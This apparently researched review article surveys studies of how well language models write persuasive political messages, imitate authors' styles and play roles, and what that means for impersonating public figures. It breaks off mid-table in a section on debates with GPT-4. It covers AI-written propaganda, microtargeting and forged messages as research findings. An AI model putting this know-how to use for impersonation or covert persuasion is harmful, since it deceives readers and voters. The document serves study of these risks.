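# How well language models write persuasive political text, imitate styles and play roles, and what this implies for impersonation

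## The three abilities and how their quality is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, so that it can write an essay, an advertisement or a speech on request. Since 2022 researchers have tested whether political text written by LLMs changes readers' minds, can follow a given writer's style, and fits a role, such as that of a party supporter or an expert. These abilities are distinct from impersonation, which means producing text and presenting it as the words of a specific real person who did not say or write it.

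The University of Passau preprint *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024) states that a wide range of research had shown that LLMs can produce "persuasive political speech, text with a pre-defined style, and role-specific content". It adds that nobody had studied on a large scale how well LLMs impersonate public figures, or how the public judges the results. From these three abilities, the researchers hypothesised that LLMs could also impersonate public figures, and they tested this on answers from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*.

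The sentence comes from the abstract, which makes a firmer claim than the paper itself. According to the introduction, LLMs only "seem (at least partly)" able to mimic authors and assume roles. The journal version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026), keeps that hedge and drops the sentence from the abstract.

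The "wide range" is also fairly narrow, since the preprint's methods section cites only one work for each ability. For political content it cites an early version of Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*; for style, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2024), *Emulating Author Style*; and for roles, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2024), *In-context impersonation reveals large language models' strengths and biases*. The introduction adds two works on tailoring messages to their readers: Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, and Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. It also adds three on political identity and bias: Simmons (2022), *Moral mimicry*; Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), *Comparing the persuasiveness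 of role-playing large language models and human experts*; and Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), *Whose opinions do language models reflect?* The journal version adds Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), *Role play with large language models*.

| Ability | What Herbold and colleagues cite the work for | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political text | Influence on political opinion | Bai and colleagues |
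| Persuasive political text | Targeted persuasive messages | Matz and colleagues; Simchon and colleagues |
| Text in a set style | Mimicking an author's language | Bhandarkar and colleagues |
| Role-specific content | Reflecting a political identity | Simmons; Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Role-specific content | Political bias | Santurkar and colleagues |
| Role-specific content | Answering as a domain expert | Salewski and colleagues |
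| Role-specific content | Role-play in general | Shanahan and colleagues (2026 version only) |

Style imitation has the least evidence of the three abilities. The only work cited for it is a feasibility study in which Bhandarkar and colleagues examined twelve models of the time and concluded that they fell short.

### Steering a model

The two ways to steer a model's writing are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes only the text the model receives. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen texts, which changes the numbers inside it that determine its output. Most studies in this field use prompting, and their prompts differ a good deal in how much information they contain.

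The simplest kind of prompt is an instruction alone. Bai and colleagues asked GPT-3, in a single request, for about 200 words in favour of a smoking ban. Matz and colleagues named a personality trait, or described it in a couple of adjectives, and asked for an advertisement to suit it. An instruction is enough when the text doesn't have to appear to come from a particular person.

Herbold and colleagues instructed the model to answer as a certain public figure and included a short biography, the first paragraph of the figure's Wikipedia article, which covers such things as career, party and offices held. This gives the model a fair idea of what the person would think but almost no information about how they talk, which must come from the model's original training.

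Researchers use sample texts to show a model the phrasing it should imitate. Bhandarkar and colleagues gave their models the first 50 or 300 words of a blog post to continue. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave theirs five pieces by an ordinary writer and a summary of what the new piece should contain. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite a stranger's text in the style of the target author. They used private emails, text messages and tweets because a famous author's books may already be in the training data. A good imitation of a novelist could therefore be partly memory, and it would be little evidence that the model can imitate a private individual.

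Fine-tuning needs far more text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on everything each of 30 authors had published. Training a copy and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author, so the harder part is getting enough text. Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study partly because ordinary users have too few writing samples for it to work, which makes them harder to imitate this way than an acclaimed novelist.

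### Measuring the effect on readers

The most direct measure of persuasion is attitude change. Researchers ask people how strongly they support a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, have some of them read a message, and ask again. A control group reads something unrelated. If both groups start with the same average support, and the control group ends at 50 and the message group at 53, the attitude change is 3 points. The control group lets researchers separate the effect of the message from the effect of being asked the same question twice.

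Bai and colleagues used this design, giving the control group texts on subjects like the history of skiing, and measured changes of roughly 2 to 4 points. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, reported a change of 9.74 points. The two results aren't comparable, because Gallegos and colleagues measured each reader before and after the message, had no control group, and deliberately picked little-discussed policies on which people were open to persuasion. Detecting small effects also takes large samples. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two versions of a label.

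An easier method is to ask readers what they think of a text. Simchon and colleagues had people rate how persuasive political advertisements seemed, from 1 to 5. Herbold and colleagues also used five-point scales, including one for perceived authenticity, meaning how likely it seemed that the named speaker had really given the answer. Other studies use other scales, and their results differ widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists some studies in which LLM messages matched or beat human ones and others in which they did worse. To compare or pool such results, researchers convert them into effect sizes.

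Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of the ratings:

d = (average of A − average of B) / standard deviation

If imitations average 3.5 and originals 3.0, and the spread is 1 point, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The rank correlation r uses only the order of the ratings. If the imitation wins 70% of comparisons with the original and loses 30%, r is 0.4. When the ratings come in matched pairs, wider gaps count for more. The choice of measure can change whether an effect is called medium or large. In their preprint, Herbold and colleagues reported a medium effect on authenticity (d = 0.66). In the journal version, they reported a large effect for the same ratings (r = −0.55), where the minus sign only reflects the order of subtraction.

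*I understand your perspective* (2026) notes that much of the work on persuasive LLMs measures people's perceptions of persuasiveness, which is different from measuring whether they were persuaded. In defence of ratings, Simchon and colleagues cited a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which found a correlation of .41 between how effective people judge a message to be and their attitudes. Even with a correction for measurement error, then, ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes. Comparing human and machine writing also requires knowing whether the better-rated of two messages changes attitudes more, and the correlation doesn't settle that. In one experiment by Matz and colleagues, personalised messages earned higher ratings but did not significantly change what people would pay or donate. *Sensed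 but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, which seems the right approach.

### Measuring likeness to an author

Authorship attribution software picks the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates. It learns each candidate's habits, such as their punctuation and favourite letter sequences, from genuine texts. With 100 candidates, random guessing is right 1% of the time. The software's accuracy on genuine texts sets the upper limit for imitations. If it identifies the right author for 60 of 100 genuine texts and attributes 30 of 100 imitations to the author being imitated, the imitations score half of that limit.

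Bhandarkar and colleagues judged their models this way, using 100 bloggers and five attribution programs. A share of this kind can make a model look better than it is. With 50-word samples, GPT-4 reached nearly 72% of the best accuracy on genuine text, but that accuracy was itself rather low because fifty words carry little style.

Topic also affects attribution, because journalists tend to cover particular subjects. Wang and colleagues had models write from a summary of a news article, without any sample of the journalist's writing. The attribution software still placed the right journalist among its top five guesses 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance and 95% for the genuine articles.

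Authorship verification judges whether two texts have the same author, or whether a known author wrote a given text, without a list of candidates. In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) use a program that computes the distance between two texts and compares it with stored distances from pairs whose authorship is known. Suppose that, compared with the new pair, 60% of same-author pairs are further apart and 10% of different-author pairs are closer together. The first share is larger, so the program classifies the new pair as "same author".

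Zeng and Nini express the result as a likelihood ratio, as forensic experts do. The ratio is how much more probable the score would be if one person had written both texts than if two had. A ratio above 1 favours a single author and has a positive logarithm, so when an imitation gets a positive value, the system has wrongly attributed it to the person imitated. Verification is usually the more realistic test of impersonation, because a family or a court with a doubtful message has one supposed author to check.

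The last measure is whether human readers can tell who or what wrote a text. Suppose 90 of 100 readers attribute a machine-written message to a human. To interpret that result, we need to know how many attribute a human-written message to a human. If the answer is also 90, readers cannot distinguish the two; if it is 100, some of them can. Bai and colleagues found that the rates were 94.4% for LLM messages and 94.7% for human ones.

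Text can pass as human without passing as the work of a particular person. To test the latter, Herbold and colleagues attributed some real answers to the wrong speaker. Readers rated these as less authentic, so they were not simply accepting whatever name they were given.

### Where the measures disagree

Wang and colleagues scored the same imitations in four ways. The percentages below are averages over three models, each given five samples of the author's writing.

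| Genre | Verification: same author | Attribution: author in top five | Closest to the author's own style profile | Detector: written by a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 96 | 90 | 60 | 9 |
| Email | 95 | 69 | 72 | 37 |
| Forum posts | 68 | 35 | 72 | 11 |
| Blogs | 19 | 44 | 83 | 9 |

The blog imitations score best in the table on style profile and by far the worst on verification. News imitations show the reverse pattern, although this is partly an artefact, since even genuine news articles matched their author's profile only 69% of the time. A researcher who reported only one column could reach very different conclusions about how well LLMs imitate people, depending on which column they chose.

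The last column measures something different. Jemama and Kumar gave models the first half of a student essay to continue, and their verifier matched 99.9% of the continuations to the student. But LLM text that matched its author was still much more predictable than human writing. Its perplexity, a measure of how surprising each next word is to a language model, averaged about 15, compared with 29.5 for the human essays. A detector can therefore still flag text as machine-made when it passes for a particular student's work.

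Human judges also disagree with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers an excerpt by a trained writer and one by a prompted model, and asked which came closer to a famous author's style. Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpt; their odds of choosing the machine's were 0.16 to 1. Other college-educated readers had no significant preference. After the researchers fine-tuned the model, both groups favoured its excerpts, and the share of its texts that a leading detector flagged fell from 97% to 3%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers. A finding that readers could not tell human from machine text therefore means little unless we know who the readers were and how the model was prompted or fine-tuned.

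Persuasion is even further removed from impersonation, because a text can persuade without sounding like anyone in particular. The messages that Bai and colleagues tested had no named author to resemble. Readers thought the writers of the LLM messages were better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human writers. The LLM messages rarely used the word "I". Such prose can move opinion by a few points, but it would be a poor imitation of a politician known for anecdotes.

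AI-written messages can persuade people even when they know that AI wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. About 92% believed what they were told, and attitude change differed by about one point between the two groups, which was not statistically significant.

A forgery can also convince its readers but fail under analysis. Zeng and Nini recount the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a cruise and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he included them in the emails. The forensic linguists on the case saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

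## Writing persuasive political messages

For persuasive political text, Herbold and colleagues relied on three experiments that Bai and colleagues ran on 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Bai's team posted the results as a preprint in 2023 and published them in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They preregistered all three experiments, filing their questions and analysis plans before collecting data. They did not predict whether people or models would write more persuasive messages, because they saw reasons to expect either.

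In the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favour of a total ban on smoking in public places, and 50 members of the public from an online panel wrote messages from the same instruction. These writers all leaned towards the ban, and the researchers promised $100 to whoever wrote the most persuasive message. Another 300 people each read five of GPT-3's messages and picked the one they thought would work best. The second experiment repeated this procedure for a ban on assault weapons, with the newer GPT-3.5. The third had no human writers and tested GPT-3.5 on a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

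The table gives the attitude change compared with the control group, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Policy | Model | LLM message | Lay writer's message | LLM message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | GPT-3 | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | GPT-3.5 | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies | GPT-3.5 | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

Every change in the table is statistically significant, and the LLM messages did about as well as the human ones, but the comparison between the two is imprecise. On smoking, the data are compatible with anything from an LLM advantage of 2.1 points to a human advantage of 1.6. On assault weapons, the range is from an LLM advantage of 0.7 points to a human advantage of 1.7, which is nearly as large as the effect of the LLM messages on that subject.

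The messages worked best on people already inclined to agree. In an exploratory analysis of the smoking and gun experiments, the LLM messages moved the strongest Democrats about 5 points more than the strongest Republicans, and the human messages moved them about 4 points more. Since the average effect was only 2 to 4 points, these gaps imply that the messages had very little effect on the strongest Republicans.

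When readers described each message's author, the LLM messages scored only 3 to 4 points out of 100 higher on knowledge and logic. They scored 7 points lower on anger, 9 lower on storytelling and slightly lower on uniqueness. The difference in uniqueness was only marginally significant after a correction for the number of traits tested. Warmth, morality, creativity and authenticity showed no significant difference.

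The authenticity result is odd because a word-counting program scored the LLM messages much lower than the human ones for authentic-sounding language (an average of 7 against 30). The LLM messages scored far higher for analytic language (83 against 59) and used "we" more often. Readers apparently did not think less of the writer for the impersonal style. Bai and colleagues suggest that the LLM messages persuaded through facts and a calm tone, and the human ones through originality, but they warn that their analysis can't establish the cause.

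They mention impersonation as a possible abuse, and worry that someone could use LLMs to pose as large numbers of citizens in letters to newspapers or elected officials. This is much easier than posing as a known politician, because nobody knows how an invented constituent should sound.

### Propaganda and human selection

A year earlier, in December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues had tested GPT-3 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six real articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to show the style and length. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles per topic.

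The 8,221 American participants each read articles on two of the topics. As a control, they also said whether they agreed with the main claims of the other four, which they had not read about.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |

The rise of 19 percentage points isn't directly comparable to the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. Goldstein and colleagues counted people who agreed with a factual claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Few readers will have had a firm opinion on that before reading the article, whereas most Americans already have an opinion on assault weapons. The propaganda result is therefore evidence that people accept unfamiliar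 claims, including false ones, from a plausible article, not that AI text can change political convictions.

The gap between GPT-3 and the original articles was small and came largely from a few failures. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended point. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6%, not significantly different from the rate for the original propaganda. Cleaning up the prompt had a similar effect (46.4%). With a cleaner prompt and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals.

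That last figure depends on hindsight, because the researchers picked the best articles by looking at how readers had responded. A propagandist would have to guess beforehand. The people who picked messages for Bai and colleagues also had to guess, and across the two experiments their choices beat unselected LLM messages by only 0.9 points, just short of statistical significance. A human editor can easily throw out an article that misses the point, but predicting which of several competent articles will persuade best seems much harder.

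The original human-written articles were also a fairly weak benchmark. They contained typing and grammar errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. Readers found GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written. In practice, language models may appeal to propagandists more for the volume of text they produce than for its quality. *Generative propaganda* examined a state-backed website before and after it adopted AI tools, and reported that the tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of topics.

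### When readers know that AI wrote the text

All of these readers judged the text without knowing its source. Palmer and Spirling (2024) varied whether readers knew the source. They collected arguments for and against positions in US politics from crowd workers and from an LLM, and asked other crowd workers which argument was stronger. Judges who did not know the source rated the LLM's arguments at least as highly as the human ones, but those who knew it preferred the human arguments.

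Gallegos and colleagues, however, found that labels made no significant difference to attitude change, so a label may not protect readers. The two findings are compatible if people rate an argument lower because of its source but are still persuaded by it. Alternatively, the label may have been less off-putting in this study because Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert model, corrected its factual errors by hand and chose policies that few people argue about. The exception was older participants, who moved about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

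The dispute over labels matters less for impersonation than for regulation. Someone who passes off a text as a senator's will put the senator's name on it instead of an AI label, so any penalty that readers impose on text labeled as AI writing won't apply. The relevant results are therefore those for text with no label or a false one.

In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of readers who saw a message with no label thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Other readers were falsely told that a human policy expert had written the message. Of these, 89% believed the claim, but it made the message hardly any more persuasive.

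A politician's name might make a message more persuasive than the label "a policy expert" would, because readers would know which side the speaker is on. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. Researchers warned some people before a conversation with an LLM that it favoured the party they opposed, and the warning made the model less persuasive. Political side presumably matters for a forged statement too, which could be more persuasive to the politician's supporters and less persuasive to opponents.

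Palmer and Spirling raise a further problem, the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that machines can write convincing political arguments, a politician can dismiss an embarrassing but genuine statement as a fake.

### Whether larger models persuade better

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. In April and May 2024, the researchers compared 24 models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the commercial models GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They trained the 22 open models to follow instructions in the same way, so that differences in this training would not distort the comparison. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as border restrictions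 and the abolition of the electoral college. The 25,982 American participants each read one message or none.

A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but the gain depended on the ratio between the sizes:

gain in points = 1.26 × ln(larger size / smaller size)

A model ten times larger therefore gains about 2.9 points, so returns diminish as models grow. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds about 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 requires 700 billion parameters. A few models with 7 to 13 billion parameters already performed about as well as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

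The researchers then tried other curves, and the best-fitting one flattened even sooner, implying that a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than a point. This forecast is less certain than the main result because the researchers had not preregistered it, several curves fitted the data almost equally well, and one of the alternatives allowed for gains of up to 5 points in future models.

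To explain the flattening, the researchers gave each message one mark for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 marks or fewer persuaded nobody. After the researchers adjusted for these marks, a model's size no longer significantly predicted its persuasiveness. The small models were mostly failing at the task, and the largest ones already had full marks, so they couldn't improve in this respect. The researchers add that the marks could be standing in for some other quality that they didn't measure.

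No model significantly outperformed the human messages, which were ten texts written by researchers that had already proved persuasive in an earlier experiment. This is a harder test than a comparison with panel members who write for a bonus, although ten texts is a small sample.

Models can improve in ways other than size. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a later study of conversations, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) raised models' persuasiveness by up to 51% through extra training and up to 27% through prompting. Those methods also made the models' claims less accurate. The ceiling in the single-message experiment therefore applies to ordinary models that nobody has trained to persuade.

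### What the pooled studies show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies that compared LLMs directly with people, including those by Bai and colleagues and Goldstein and colleagues. The studies had 17,422 participants in total and provided 12 comparisons. The pooled difference was a Hedges' g of 0.02 (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093), where a positive value favours the LLMs. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.

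On average there was no detectable difference, and any real one is probably below a tenth of a standard deviation. A difference that small could still matter to a campaign, because single messages have small effects to begin with. If support for a policy has a standard deviation of 25 points, the top of the interval is an LLM advantage of 2.3 points, about as much as many messages achieve in total. The pooled result does rule out a large advantage for either side.

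The studies recruited mainly Americans from online panels such as Prolific, and every comparison used separate groups for the human and the machine messages. Only one study personalised its messages. The models range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. The studies differ in format and subject. Seven of the comparisons involve single messages and five involve conversations, and the subjects include vaccination and a quiz as well as politics. The researchers estimate that about 76% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

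What those differences are is hard to say. Taken one at a time, neither the model, the subject nor the format made a significant difference. When the researchers put all three into one regression, several did:

| Condition | Change in g |
|---|---|
| Single message instead of conversation | −0.49 |
| Politics instead of health | −0.22 |
| Claude 3 models instead of GPT-4 models | −0.24 |
| GPT-3 models instead of GPT-4 models | +0.22 |

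For a single political message by GPT-4, the regression predicts −0.27, which clearly favors the human writers. That is 0.44, the value for a GPT-4 conversation about health, minus 0.49 and 0.22. But none of the seven studies tested GPT-4 on single political messages, and when Hackenburg and colleagues did so in their model-size experiment, GPT-4-Turbo performed about as well as the human texts. The regression also puts GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. It estimates six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers who ran it warn that it may be fitting noise. The advantage of conversation is plausible on other grounds, but I² and regression tables from seven studies can't establish it.

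In the more recent *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents carried out a meta-analysis on nearly the same question, from the literature search to the statistics. The agents pooled 20 results from eight studies and reached a different answer, a small but significant LLM advantage (g = 0.143, interval 0.059 to 0.226). Taherinezhad and colleagues describe this as broadly in line with the earlier estimate, since the two differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too generous for this subject because it is larger than either estimate, so it can't distinguish a small advantage from none.

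There are also reasons to prefer the earlier figure. The agents missed two of the original seven studies and included a study of which messages people liked, which one of the original meta-analysts judged irrelevant. Their question was also looser, allowing comparisons with any message not written by an LLM. Still, they found two relevant studies that the earlier search had not included, and the true average could well be slightly above zero.

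### Debate speeches

A speech has to sustain an argument for longer than a 200-word message does. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared speeches by GPT-4.1 with speeches by expert human debaters. The 152 human speeches, on 76 topics, were taken from the material of Project Debater, an IBM system that argued against people in live debates. GPT-4.1 wrote two speeches of about 600 words on each topic to match them. Five AI judges scored every speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side, and all five gave GPT-4.1 the higher average.

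Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that no human raters checked this result. They chose AI judges whose rankings agreed well with people's on 631 older speeches, each rated by 15 human annotators. But the machine-made speeches in that set came from GPT-2 and other systems of its time, so this agreement is weak evidence about whether people and AI judges would agree on the polished prose of GPT-4.1. Even on the older speeches, the scores differed. One of the best judges gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, nearly two points lower than the human raters did.

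The comparison may also have been unfair to the debaters. Their speeches were transcribed from recordings, and transcribed speech tends to look untidy next to text composed in writing. Consistent with this, one judge's explanations praised GPT-4.1's speeches above all for being clear and coherent. Two of the judges were models from companies other than OpenAI, so a preference for text from their own model family is a less likely explanation.

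Later work gives more reason for caution about automated scores. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests of persuasion on the same 15 models. The rankings barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.25, and seven different models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 was top on two tests and bottom on a third. Part of the reason is that some models refuse manipulative tasks and score zero for them, which lowers their rank even if they argue well. Dementaviciute and colleagues also note that tests which score the quality of an argument agree with human raters much better than tests which simulate a change of belief. The debate study used the more reliable kind of test, but it relied on a machine's ratings of the speeches and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

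Human assessments of comparable material are smaller. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025) compared arguments prepared by college debaters with arguments by GPT-4o, which the researchers interpreted with a debate expert of more than ten years' experience. They found no significant difference in credibility or emotional appeal. GPT-4o supplied more facts, and the students gave more reasoning about causes and effects. The test of emotional appeal had a sample of 30, so it could detect only a large difference, and the material was prepared evidence and summaries rather than finished speeches. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than skilled, well-paid humans, but it tested them in conversation.

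### Which humans the models match

"As persuasive as humans" means something different in nearly every one of these studies. Bai and colleagues used lay writers as the human comparison, and they state that experts might still write better appeals. A campaign with professional staff learns little from that comparison, but it is the right one for fake letters from constituents, because real constituents are lay writers too.

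In an experiment on party role-play, GPT-4 wrote messages that rivalled those of political consultants. Consultants may not be much harder to match than motivated amateurs, however. Bai and colleagues cite research in which political practitioners were poor at predicting which messages would persuade the public, so experience may add only a little to a 200-word message.

Chatbots can also be compared with finished campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 14. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections, so the result doesn't show whether the model's writing was better than the campaign's.

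None of these experiments compared an LLM's message with one written by a politician, or put a politician's name on the LLM's text. People often judge a politician's words by the politician's record, party and reputation before they consider the argument. Lay writers have none of these advantages and must persuade by argument alone. So when an LLM matches lay writers, the result shows only that it could supply a forger with a reasonably persuasive case for a policy.

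## Adapting the message to the reader and arguing in conversation

A language model can use facts about readers, such as their age, party or personality, to write a separate message for each one, which is known as microtargeting. It can also talk with readers, find out what they object to and respond. Campaigns have long done both with human staff, who have to write each tailored letter and knock on each door, but a model can do the writing for thousands of people at once.

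Herbold and colleagues cite two studies of tailoring, by Matz and colleagues and by Simchon and colleagues, and both found that tailoring a message to its reader makes it more persuasive. Larger experiments suggest that tailoring adds little and that conversation adds considerably more.

### Tailoring messages to personality

Matz and colleagues ran seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. Most of the experiments used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the first experiment, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. The 120 participants marked on a scale which ad in each pair they found more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

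People one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the advertisement for extraverts. The equivalent standardised coefficients were 0.36 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, while agreeableness had no significant effect. In a repeat with 471 people, the three significant effects shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29. Telling some of these participants that an AI had written the advertisements made no significant difference, nor did telling others that it had also aimed them at particular personalities.

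For a political test, ChatGPT wrote five short speeches in favour of climate action, each appealing to a different moral value. The 192 participants divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the matching speech, with coefficients of 0.17 to 0.25. The effect was not significant for care or purity. Across the paper, 20 of the 33 effects were significant.

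Nearly all of these tests compare a message that suits the reader with one written for somebody else. If an extravert prefers the extravert's advertisement to the introvert's, the first may be unusually good or the second unusually off-putting, and Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Only their last experiment included generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote personalised ones for 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew, and each person rated both kinds. The personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome did better, but the difference (Cohen's d of 0.16) was below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The difference for Nike sneakers was not significant. The experiment did not test political messages.

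Simchon and colleagues worked with political advertisements throughout, in four experiments with between 440 and 804 British participants each. They tailored to a single trait, openness to experience. Software estimated how much each advertisement would appeal to open-minded people, and the researchers then calculated how badly it suited each participant:

mismatch = |participant's openness − advertisement's openness|

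Both quantities are in standard deviations. Two of the experiments used real Facebook advertisements. For the others, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote real advertisements to suit people with high or low openness.

| Advertisements | Change in rated persuasiveness per unit of mismatch |
|---|---|
| Real, first experiment | −0.07 |
| Real, second experiment | −0.08 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | −0.01 (not significant) |
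| Rewritten by ChatGPT | −0.03 |

The effect was weaker for the models' versions than for the real advertisements. Simchon and colleagues call the effects "rather small" but argue that they could still matter in a close election. They estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count someone as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of a five-point scale, which is a much smaller change than changing their vote.

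The advantage may at least be hard to remove. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings in three further experiments, and personality-matched advertisements kept an advantage even with the warning.

### Why other experiments found no gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, measured attitudes before and after a message instead of asking for ratings. They ran one experiment on immigration (1,862 Americans) and another on political topics in schools (1,819). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

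- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's demographic and political details
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly, with the same details to hand
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions and let participants find their own reasons to change their minds

They expected persuasion to rise in that order, but it didn't. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on attitudes toward immigration.

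*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared messages that GPT-4 wrote on four policies using up to nine facts about the reader, no such facts, or deliberately wrong ones.

| Message | Average attitude change, in points |
|---|---|
| No facts about the reader | 6.20 |
| Correct facts | 4.83 |
| Wrong facts | 3.12 |

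Only the generic message and the one based on wrong facts differed significantly. Giving the model more facts did not help significantly either. Readers of the correctly tailored messages were 3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic ones to think that an AI had written them.

This partly reconciles the results. A badly matched message can do worse than a generic one, so experiments that compare good matches with bad ones can find an effect even when tailoring is no better than a good generic message. The outcomes also differ, since Matz and Simchon mainly measured how persuasive a message seemed. A message written for an extravert may also differ more from the generic version than one written for a 45-year-old graduate. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of each text and found that the arguments were much the same whether or not GPT-4 had tailored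 them.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest other reasons. The best case for a policy may depend on the policy itself and little on who is reading. GPT-4's messages may also get a group's beliefs wrong, or irritate its members by stereotyping them. These explanations are hard to separate. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating the null result as proof that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, and said they expected other methods to find an advantage.

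Tailoring by an LLM probably does make messages more persuasive, but the gain is small. In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations in three ways, including training models on participants' details and opinions. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of this size.

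### Debating with GPT-4

The strongest evidence for tailoring comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 Americans to debate either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent was given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers also sorted topics into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them, which made 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3) with 50 debates each.

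The researchers assigned sides at random, so many people had to defend a view they didn't hold. Each side had four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of ending closer to the opponent's view |
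|---|---|
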